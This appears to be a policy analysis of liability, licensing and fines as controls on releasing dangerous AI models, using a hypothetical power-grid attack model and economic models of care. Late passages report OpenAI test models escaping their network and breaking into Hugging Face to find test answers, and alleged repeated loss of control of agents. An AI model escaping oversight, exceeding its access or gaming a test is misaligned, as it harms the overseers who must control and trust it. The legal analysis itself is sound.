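# Liability, licensing and fines as legal controls on the release of dangerous AI models

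## Model releases and the three legal instruments

Governments use legal controls on the release of AI models to try to keep dangerous models from reaching the public, or to hold developers responsible for the damage if one does. The three main instruments are liability, licensing and fines. Liability requires a developer to compensate people harmed by its model. A release license is government permission that a developer must have before releasing a model. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the state for breaking a safety rule. Governments have used all three for decades on drugs, aircraft and power stations, but their use on AI is recent and patchy. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the laws' common themes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident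 reporting. The European Union regulates such models through its AI Act.

How much any of these instruments can achieve depends heavily on the form in which the developer releases the model.

### Weights and the two kinds of release

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. California's SB 53 (2025), the earliest of the three state laws, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that producing the weights takes enormous resources, while anyone who already has them can cheaply fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new material to change its behavior.

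Release means making a model available outside the company that developed it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, copy, change and run them. (Strictly, "open source" means releasing more, including the training data and code, which many developers of supposedly open models withhold.) SB 53 covers both forms with the verb "deploy", which applies whenever a developer lets an outsider use, change or copy a model or build it into other software. It exempts access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so a developer that gives outside testers access to an unreleased model has not deployed it.

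Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that gives real help with attacks on power grids. Given an electricity utility's control software, it finds usable flaws and writes the code to exploit them. The developer releases this grid model as a hosted service, and a month later an employee notices that one customer has been asking almost only about substation controllers. The developer can read that customer's requests to see how far the work has got, and suspend the account. It can also block similar requests from everybody else, retrain the model and swap in the corrected version overnight, or withdraw the model altogether. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same powers over hosted access, and adds that the developer can limit how fast anyone uses the model.

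If the developer had published the weights, it would probably never have heard of this customer. It could still post a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the original would stay on every disk that held it, and its holders could strip out any safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of a Chinese open-weight model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The center downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so no request went through Z.ai, the company that made the model. An attacker could likewise download and run the model without sending any requests through Z.ai.

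Many honest users also want the developer to be absent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists the advantages of open-weight models as private hosting, freedom to adapt them, and a stable base that no provider can change or retire. A utility's security team, for example, might well prefer to study flaws in its substations on a machine that sends no data to anyone. But AISI also judges that releasing the weights permanently removes the options of monitoring, updating safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model.

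Hardware is a weaker barrier than the size of these models suggests. In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. But people can rent chips or pay a hosting company by use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The same run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

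A hosted model keeps its advantages only while its weights stay secret. A thief who copies them has everything that someone who downloads open weights has, so SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

### What the laws count as dangerous

"Dangerous" has a narrower meaning in these statutes than in ordinary speech. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things listed in the statute.

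The statute covers three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, such as coaching an untrained person through growing and spreading a lethal pathogen. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An example is a model that breaks into a hospital network unsupervised and shuts down the equipment. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server and continuing to operate there. The statute excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

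The grid model fits this definition poorly. If criminals direct the model step by step and use it for expert advice, a human is overseeing the cyberattack, and the clause on expert-level help covers only the four kinds of weapon. On the plain wording, a billion-dollar blackout could then fall outside "catastrophic risk". If the same criminals give the model a target and leave it unsupervised, the blackout probably falls inside. A legislator worried about power grids would do better to add attacks on critical infrastructure to the clause on expert-level help than to rely on how closely the attackers supervised the model.

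New York's law now has the same problem, because in March 2026 the state amended its RAISE Act to replace its own term with California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss.

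These laws also apply only to certain developers. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its systemic-risk class from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Counting operations lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. A grid model trained efficiently enough to stay below California's threshold would fall outside the state's definition, however capable it was of opening circuit breakers. The California legislature seems to have anticipated this problem.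 It acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need their own legislation, and it ordered a yearly review of the definitions.

### Liability, license and penalty on one power grid

Attackers use the grid model to black out a city for four days in January. People die in unheated homes, a hospital loses its generators, and factories lose their stock.

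Under liability, the victims sue the developer and a court decides whether it must pay for their losses. What they have to prove depends on the type of liability. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, so the victims might try to show that careful developers test for this kind of ability before release and that this one did not. Under strict liability, the victims still have to connect the model to the blackout, but the developer pays even if it took every possible precaution. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products, so the victims would argue that the model was released without a safeguard it should have had. In practice that can come close to negligence, since many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Liability applies after a blackout, so it prevents one only insofar as the prospect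 of paying makes the developer more careful beforehand.

A release license applies before anyone is hurt. The developer submits the grid model to a regulator, which examines it and then refuses permission, grants it, or grants it with conditions, such as keeping the model hosted. Release without permission is unlawful, even if the developer was careful or the model might have done no harm.

Without such a requirement, the developer decides whether to release a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI handled gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. The company delayed the release for extra safety tests, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability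 and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's procedure may have been sound, but no outside body was responsible for checking it.

The word "license" causes confusion here because it can mean either the state's permission to release a model or the conditions a developer places on its users. The license Meta publishes with its model weights is of the second kind. Such terms of use rest on copyright or contract, and the developer has to enforce them. They do little against a determined attacker. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms expressly forbade. A bill that calls for "licensing of open-weight models" should therefore specify who grants the license and who must obtain it.

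A civil penalty needs neither a victim nor a regulator's prior approval. Suppose the developer has published a safety framework promising to test every new model for attacks on infrastructure, and it releases the grid model untested. Even if nobody ever misuses the model, the developer has broken a rule and the state can fine it. SB 53 works this way. A large frontier developer faces a penalty, up to a fixed maximum for each violation, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or departs from its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Some of the act's duties also bind smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause refers only to large ones.

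SB 53 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It gives blackout victims no new right to compensation, but it preserves any rights they have under other law. A developer could therefore comply fully with the act and still lose a negligence suit. It could also break several of the act's rules without owing anyone compensation, if no one was harmed.

### How soon a restricted capability becomes downloadable

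If the regulator refuses to license the grid model, that model stays off the market, but other developers can still reach the same ability, and some of them publish their weights. The refusal mostly delays the ability's release, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the delay.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability, looking back from each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that had scored as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release.

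For a grid attack, hacking skill matters more than general ability, and open models seem somewhat further behind in it. AISI put them 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gave a similar figure. A model half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in Barry's comparison, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per browser release.

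The estimates vary a good deal with the test. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found that it performed comparably on short hacking tasks to a closed model only 5 months older. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, which may explain the difference. If so, the longer figures are more accurate. Most of the 2026 estimates are between 3 and 8 months.

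Based on AISI's range, an open-weight equivalent of a grid model that first became publicly available in early December 2026 would appear between April and July 2027. A refused license might extend that wait a little, because the published lags are measured between public releases and rivals learn less from a model that nobody outside the company can use, but a much longer delay can't be counted on. The developer's nationality also matters. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, nearly three times Kimi's lag at the same stage. A law that held back only American developers would therefore leave Kimi's shorter lag unchanged.

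## Choosing between control before release and liability after harm

A legislature that wants developers to take more care can have officials set the precautions before a release, or it can let developers choose their own precautions and have courts make them pay for any harm. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed a standard way to compare the two. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the better choice depends on four things: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. "Regulation" here means a standard that a party must meet before it may go ahead, so a compulsory safety test and a release license both count.

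Liability works well for an accident like a tree felled in a backyard hitting the neighbor's garage. The person felling the tree knows the risk far better than any agency, can probably pay for the garage, and can't hide who did it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) contrasts this accident with nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects, where losses can exceed a company's assets and victims may be unable to trace an illness to its source. The release of a frontier AI model shares features with both kinds of accident, because the developer usually knows its model best but the damage could be on the scale of a nuclear accident.

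In the same paper's model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x + p(x) × h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. Under liability, the party instead minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue, *y* is the party's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of harm and assets. If *q* is below 1, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the party takes too little care.

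### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose that releasing the grid model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blackout costing $500 billion. The expected harm, or the loss multiplied by its probability, is $500 million. A $100 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, so society gains $400 million on average if the developer takes it. But the developer has only $50 billion in assets, which is the most it could lose after a blackout. Its expected loss is therefore at most a thousandth of that, or $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs would not spend $100 million on the precaution.

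Shavell (1986) analyzed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court could award, so even a very rich company can be judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The grid model's developer would need more than $100 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, and more than $200 billion if victims had only a 50% chance of suing successfully.

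A rule that requires the precaution doesn't depend on the developer's assets in this way. The state still needs a penalty to enforce the rule, but if violations are always discovered, the penalty only has to exceed the $100 million that the developer would save by disobeying, and a $50 billion company can pay that.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payout less likely. Suppose the $100 million precaution only halves the risk, and the developer has $150 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $150 million without the precaution and $175 million with it ($75 million in damages plus the $100 million cost), so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, spending the $100 million removes the $150 million in expected damages, so the developer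 takes the precaution, provided that courts recognize it as reasonable care. A developer with $50 billion skips it under either rule.

Dari Mattiacci (2003) added that the effect of being judgment-proof depends largely on the kind of precaution. An emergency shut-off that limited the blackout's damage to $200 billion, without making a blackout less likely, would save society $300 million on average. But the developer has only $50 billion and would lose all of it in a blackout with or without the shut-off, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to buy one.

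Shavell pointed out that a company that meets a safety standard still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may go ahead with an activity it ought to drop. If no precaution worked and the release would earn the developer $200 million, it would release the model, since it expects to pay only $50 million. Society would be worse off unless the release benefited other people by more than $300 million. A regulator could prevent that release by refusing a license, but not by requiring precautions.

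### What the regulator and the developer know

The rule succeeds in the example because the regulator knows that the required precaution works. Suppose instead that the regulator must choose one of several $100 million measures that look equally promising, and only one of them works. The rule then costs $100 million whether or not the choice is right, but saves $500 million only if it is. The regulator must be right one time in five for the rule to break even.

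| Control used alone | Average net gain to society per release |
| --- | --- |
| Liability, developer with $50 billion | $0 |
| Liability, developer with $150 billion that knows which measure works | $400 million |
| Required measure, regulator always right | $400 million |
| Required measure, regulator right half the time | $150 million |
| Required measure, regulator right one time in ten | –$50 million |

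A regulator's ignorance is a good argument for liability only if the developer can pay for the harm and knows better than the regulator which measure to take. For a developer with $50 billion in assets, control before release works better than liability even if the regulator is wrong half the time. The developer's own ignorance also weakens liability. If it has only even odds of choosing the right measure, it needs $200 billion in assets, instead of $100 billion, before it will pay for one.

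For the grid model, the developer and the government each know things the other doesn't. The developer knows how it trained the model, what the model did in tests and what each safeguard would cost. The government may know which substations run vulnerable software and who has been probing them. Shavell extended the basic model to cover a regulator with such knowledge, and found that regulation helps most when the danger is much greater than the private parties believe. When the danger is much smaller than they believe, liability alone makes them careful enough.

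A regulator may also be unable to tell risky developers from safe ones, in which case it has to hold them all to one standard. Shavell gave a numerical example in which the parties' accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single standard made each party spend $86.12 on care, too much for those who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. Liability did better than that standard when the parties had $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the second case, the most dangerous party still expects to pay 30% of the harm it does, while the developer of the grid model expects to pay at most 10%. The point at which a standard becomes better than liability depends on the numbers chosen, but the grid model looks well past it. There are also few enough frontier developers that a regulator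 could examine each release separately, though this would add expense.

### Untraceable harm and the cost of checking

Some victims never sue because they don't find out what caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may not find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was. When the damage is spread over many people, each victim may lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

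A four-day blackout would be easier to trace than a thousand small thefts, because investigators would spend months establishing how it happened. This is true even if the attackers ran open weights and left the developer no record of their requests. Developers are therefore more likely to be sued for a catastrophe than for small harms, but liability still tends to fail because they can't pay for a catastrophe and often escape suit for the small harms they could pay for.

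Liability costs less to run than control before release because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to check every release, including the great majority that would have been harmless. Shavell (2012) showed that this holds for negligence in particular, and that courts should examine each case in more detail than a regulator does because they have fewer to examine.

This advantage is worth more when the expected harm is larger. If a $50 million review of the grid model led to the precaution, society would still come out $350 million ahead. A customer-service chatbot with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $50 million of harm has an expected harm of $50,000, and almost any serious review would cost more than that.

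### Whether tort law should fill gaps or lead

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that others have caused them. In *Lawfare* in 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued for using it as a stopgap until the United States has proper AI regulation, and as a supplement afterwards. They value it because courts can judge each case on its facts without anyone keeping a rulebook up to date, and because an industry will find it harder to win over many courts than one agency. If they had to choose, though, they would probably choose regulation. Developers can't pay for the largest harms, and tort doctrine develops slowly, since most claims settle and a judgment can come years or even decades after the filing. Courts also have no good way to compensate people for damage to an election.

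They also raise the problem of overconfidence. The developers keenest to release tend to be those that most underestimate the danger, and liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to cause harm. In the worked example, a developer that puts the chance of a blackout at 1 in 100,000 expects damages of $5 million, even if it could pay the full $500 billion. It would therefore skip the $100 million precaution however rich it was. Because the error is in the developer's estimate of the risk, the remedy is a rule that applies whatever the developer believes, rather than more assets or larger damages awards up to the full loss.

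The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied that liability should lead because it directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers gain from releases while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that a tax does this well for carbon emissions because the damage from an extra ton is fairly easy to estimate. Nobody can put a comparable price on a particular decision in training a model. Liability avoids that difficulty. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) observed that the state doesn't have to work out the expected harm when injurers pay for the harm that actually occurs. The same paper notes the drawback that some injurers will escape suit.

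Much of Weil's case for liability rests on agencies understanding frontier models less well than the laboratories do, so that some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. A jury at least decides after seeing how a system failed. Once a company has complied with the rules, it also has little reason to look for better safeguards, whereas strict liability keeps it paying for harm until it finds them. This is a strong point because, as Weil says, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

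The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage development that does more good than harm, because developers would pay for the harm without collecting all of the benefit. Weil would subsidize the benefits that developers can't collect, and holds that properly applied strict liability deters only releases whose risks outweigh their benefits. His argument depends on courts setting damages roughly right. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) showed that when courts make mistakes, the unpredictable risk of litigation can deter useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can then leave society better off. A legislator's concern for innovation therefore doesn't by itself favor liability.

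Weil concedes that ordinary damages aren't enough for very large harms, and proposes punitive damages, meaning damages above the victims' loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. This works only if smaller accidents come first. If the grid model's first serious failure is the $500 billion blackout, no court will have had an earlier case in which to charge the developer for the risk. Weil admits that the approach works badly if such warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer without cover or enough capital of its own couldn't deploy, so this requirement is a form of control before release in which the insurer does the checking.

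Weil also accepts that some direct regulation of open-weight releases may be justified, because liability would not cover all the harm they contribute to. If a terrorist group modified an open model to build a bioweapon, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer liable. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese laboratories learned from its open model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and a rushed OpenAI system then hurt someone.

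Weil's argument is more convincing for harms that victims can trace and the developer can pay for. For the $500 billion blackout, van der Merwe and colleagues are more convincing, because their position requires only a regulator that is right reasonably often, while Weil's requires either earlier accidents that serve as warnings or an insurer willing to cover the loss.

### Liability in place of the EU's risk categories

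Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) made a different case for liability in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few practices and imposing detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter ones on the rest. They objected that this approach works backward from an enormous range of possible harms, and that some of the duties were impossible to meet. For example, the draft required training data to be complete and free of errors, but a developer can check for errors only by comparing the data with something already close to the truth. The draft also relied on human overseers, who can't read every output and will seldom catch a rare failure by sampling.

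One proposal is to impose liability for harmful outcomes and divide it between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the system. For a license-plate reader at a parking garage, the developer would be liable for failing to update it when the country changes its plates, and the garage for failing to guard against fake plates. Developer and deployer would share liability for attempts to manipulate a chatbot that keeps learning from its users. For systems in continuous use, both would have a duty to correct unlawful results quickly.

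Garoupa and a co-author modeled shared liability for accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows what the other's precautions cost. In their model, care by one party makes liability less likely for both, so both take too little care, and regulation works better than liability. A developer and a utility could be in this position if each expected the other to screen requests about substations.

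The proposal assumes that the developer can find and fix a fault once someone complains, and that the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. These assumptions hold fairly well when a hosted chatbot libels people, but neither holds for a blackout. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may still ban AI applications in advance if their risks resemble those of nuclear technology. Their argument is a good reason not to require detailed prior approval for ordinary uses of AI, but it offers little help with the few releases that might be catastrophic.

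### Conditions a legislator can check

A legislator can start with the developer's assets and insurance. If their total, multiplied by the chance of an accident and the chance of a successful suit, is less than the cost of the precautions, liability won't give the developer enough financial reason to take them. The chance of an accident will be a rough guess, but for the grid model the conclusion holds even if the guess is a third too low.

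Outside tests can show how much the regulator knows. If independent teams test the same safeguard and agree that it works, the law can require it. If they disagree, and the developer can pay for the worst plausible harm, liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, who probably knows best. If the developer can't pay, the regulator can still refuse the release, because it needs to know only that the model is too dangerous, not which precaution would make it safe. The same tests can also show whether a developer is overconfident. If its estimate of the risk is far below everyone else's, the prospect of damages will do little to restrain it.

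Incident reports, which SB 53 already requires for serious cases, could show how often investigators identify the model involved and whether small failures come before large ones. If the reports mostly describe small accidents that investigators traced to a model, that would favor liability. Checks before release would make more sense if there were few reports or if investigators seldom identified the model. A short record, however, can't show that smaller failures will precede the first large one.

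The choice also depends on how the model is released. A lawsuit over a hosted model may prevent a second accident, because the developer can then correct the model. If the weights are open, the lawsuit can lead the developer to change its next release, but the developer can't correct the copies already downloaded.

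## Establishing what developers already owe under existing law

A developer in the United States can owe damages for a blackout even without an AI statute, because negligence law already applies to almost anyone whose activities injure others. The victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the blackout, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered. These rules vary by state. Courts have decided few cases about general-purpose models, so predicting how they would treat the grid model requires drawing on older cases about other dangerous products and on recent suits over chatbots.

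### Duty and reasonable care

Duty is usually the easiest step. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone must take reasonable care not to physically harm people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer therefore owes this duty to strangers as well as customers. If a criminal used the model to harm people, the developer would argue that there is normally no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The victims would reply that the developer created the danger by releasing the model.

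The number of victims could be an obstacle to holding a developer liable. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant sued Con Edison after he fell on his building's dark stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout. The utility had been grossly negligent, but New York's highest court, wanting to keep liability within manageable bounds, held that it owed him no duty because he had no contract with it for the building's common areas. A court that would protect a utility from such claims might also protect an AI developer whose model someone used to cause a blackout, since the developer is a step further removed from the harm.

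Courts often decide whether the developer breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality, in which leaving out a precaution is careless if *B < P × L*, where *B* is the precaution's cost, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. For the grid model, *B* is $100 million and *L* is $500 billion, so the omission was careless if *P* was above 1 in 5,000. The victims' experts might estimate *P* at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's experts at 1 in 100,000. The jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have believed before the release.

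What counts as reasonable testing is just as uncertain. A developer that never tested for attacks on electrical equipment, when its competitors did, is in a weak position, but one that tested competently for two weeks and missed an ability that attackers took two months to find has a much better defense. The test should also match the form of release. If a developer publishes the weights, testing only the version with safeguards on is not enough, because attackers can easily change that version. OpenAI trained a malicious copy of gpt-oss before publishing the weights, so plaintiffs can point to a test that another developer has carried out.

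### Industry practice, published promises and internal records

Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. But following industry practice doesn't guarantee a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A developer that released a model's weights without testing the model therefore couldn't defend itself solely by showing that some rivals had done the same.

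The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are also useful evidence. If a developer promised to test every model against simulated substations and didn't, the victims can show the jury the promise and the lack of test records. The promise shows that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution feasible, though it doesn't set the legal standard, since the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. Because frameworks can be used against them in court, developers have a reason to write vague ones. A legislator who wants the frameworks to be useful evidence should therefore specify what they must contain.

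Breaking a statute can be even stronger evidence of negligence. Many courts treat the violation as negligence in itself ("negligence per se") if legislators passed the statute to protect people like the victims from this sort of harm. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that four suits against OpenAI use this theory, alleging that the company broke California's law against aiding suicide.

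SB 53 would be harder for the blackout victims to use. A human-directed attack on the grid may fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and most of the act's duties concern publishing and reporting. A failure to publish or report would not itself cause a blackout. The victims' best argument would be that the developer skipped a test promised in its framework and that the test would have exposed the danger. If the developer did comply with the act, that would not be a complete defense unless the legislature had made it one.

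To prove any of this, the victims need the developer's internal records. The most useful would be its test plans and results, its own estimate of the risk, the cost of the safeguards it rejected, and any messages in which employees objected to the release. If the model was hosted, the victims would also want the attackers' requests and any alerts those requests triggered. In American courts, plaintiffs can demand such records, generally once their suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

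Courts can sometimes act faster. In April 2026, about a week after a woman sued, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs of the alleged stalker who had threatened her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). With an open-weight model, victims would depend on what investigators could recover from the attackers' machines.

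California is already in a dispute with OpenAI over records. KQED reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test found an unknown software flaw, moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the intrusion.

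California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, after the Hugging Face hack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

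The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is an activity that endangers the community at large. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, so a win wouldn't compensate a victim. But the evidence would be much the same in a negligence suit over an escaped model, and the plaintiff there wouldn't have to answer the argument that an outside criminal caused the harm.

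Good records also protect careful developers. A dated report showing that the company tested whether its model could help attack a power grid, had outsiders check the results and explained its decision would be its best evidence of reasonable care. But the same file might contain an engineer's warning that managers overruled, so companies are tempted to write less down. Legislators can reduce that temptation by requiring developers to record tests and release decisions and keep the records for several years. Developers have less reason to fear fixing a model after an accident, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence.

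### The attacker's crime and the difference the model made

Even a careless developer can escape liability if a court decides that an attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb. They argued that it had sold explosive-grade material as fertilizer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it considered the bombing an unforeseeable crime that was enough by itself to cause the deaths.

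AI developers would find it harder to call misuse unforeseeable, because they have spent years warning about it. Four nonprofit groups sued five developers in November 2026, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes many such warnings. In one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. General statements like this would help the blackout victims less than a safety framework that names attacks on power grids, because the victims need to show that a specific crime was foreseeable.

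In some states, a developer may not be liable for misuse of its model even if the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly on policy grounds, and expect states to differ over AI in the same way. Where a court allows the claim, the jury decides whether the developer took adequate care against the misuse.

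The victims also have to prove that the blackout probably wouldn't have happened if the developer had been careful. The civil standard is "more likely than not", which roughly means that the carelessness must have more than doubled the attackers' chances of success. Suppose attackers who tried had a 60% chance of succeeding with the grid model as released, and would have had a 20% chance if the developer had taken reasonable care. Care would have prevented 40 of every 60 successful attacks, or two-thirds, so the victims would win on this point. If the attackers would have had a 35% chance even with reasonable care, care would have prevented only 25 of the 60. The victims would ordinarily recover nothing, although the developer's carelessness had made the attack much more likely to succeed.

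This comparison depends on which other models were available. If the grid model came out in early December 2026 and the attack took place in January, the attackers would probably have had no open-weight equivalent. By August 2027 several might exist, and the developer could argue that the attackers would have downloaded one of those instead. So the same careless release is easier to connect to an early attack than to a late one.

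An open-weight release also makes causation harder to prove. Even if the victims prove that the developer carelessly left out a filter for requests about substation controllers, the developer can argue that the attackers would have removed the filter in an afternoon, so its absence didn't cause the blackout. The victims would do better to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, which requires them to show that a reasonable developer would have kept this model hosted or withheld it. If somebody else modified the weights before the attack, the court must also decide how to treat that party.

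### Losses that negligence law leaves out

American negligence law mainly compensates injury to people and damage to property. People who lose only money usually can't recover it from a stranger, however careless the stranger was. California's highest court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. The court held that local businesses couldn't recover the income they lost when their customers left, because the leak had not injured their staff or damaged their property.

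After the blackout, the families of people who died in unheated homes could claim damages, and so could a factory whose stock spoiled, but a shop that merely closed for four days probably couldn't. The rule reduces deterrence in the same way as a shortage of assets. If more than four-fifths of the $500 billion loss were purely economic, the developer would owe less than $100 billion, the liability at which the precaution pays for itself. Even a developer with unlimited money would then have too little reason to buy it.

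### Whether an AI model is a product

Victims who sue under product liability can avoid part of the argument about whether the developer was careless. American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For a design defect, some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable safer design. The blackout victims would probably prefer the second test, because ordinary consumers have few expectations about how a model handles substation software. As a safer design, they could propose a model that refused requests involving such software, or a hosted release instead of open weights.

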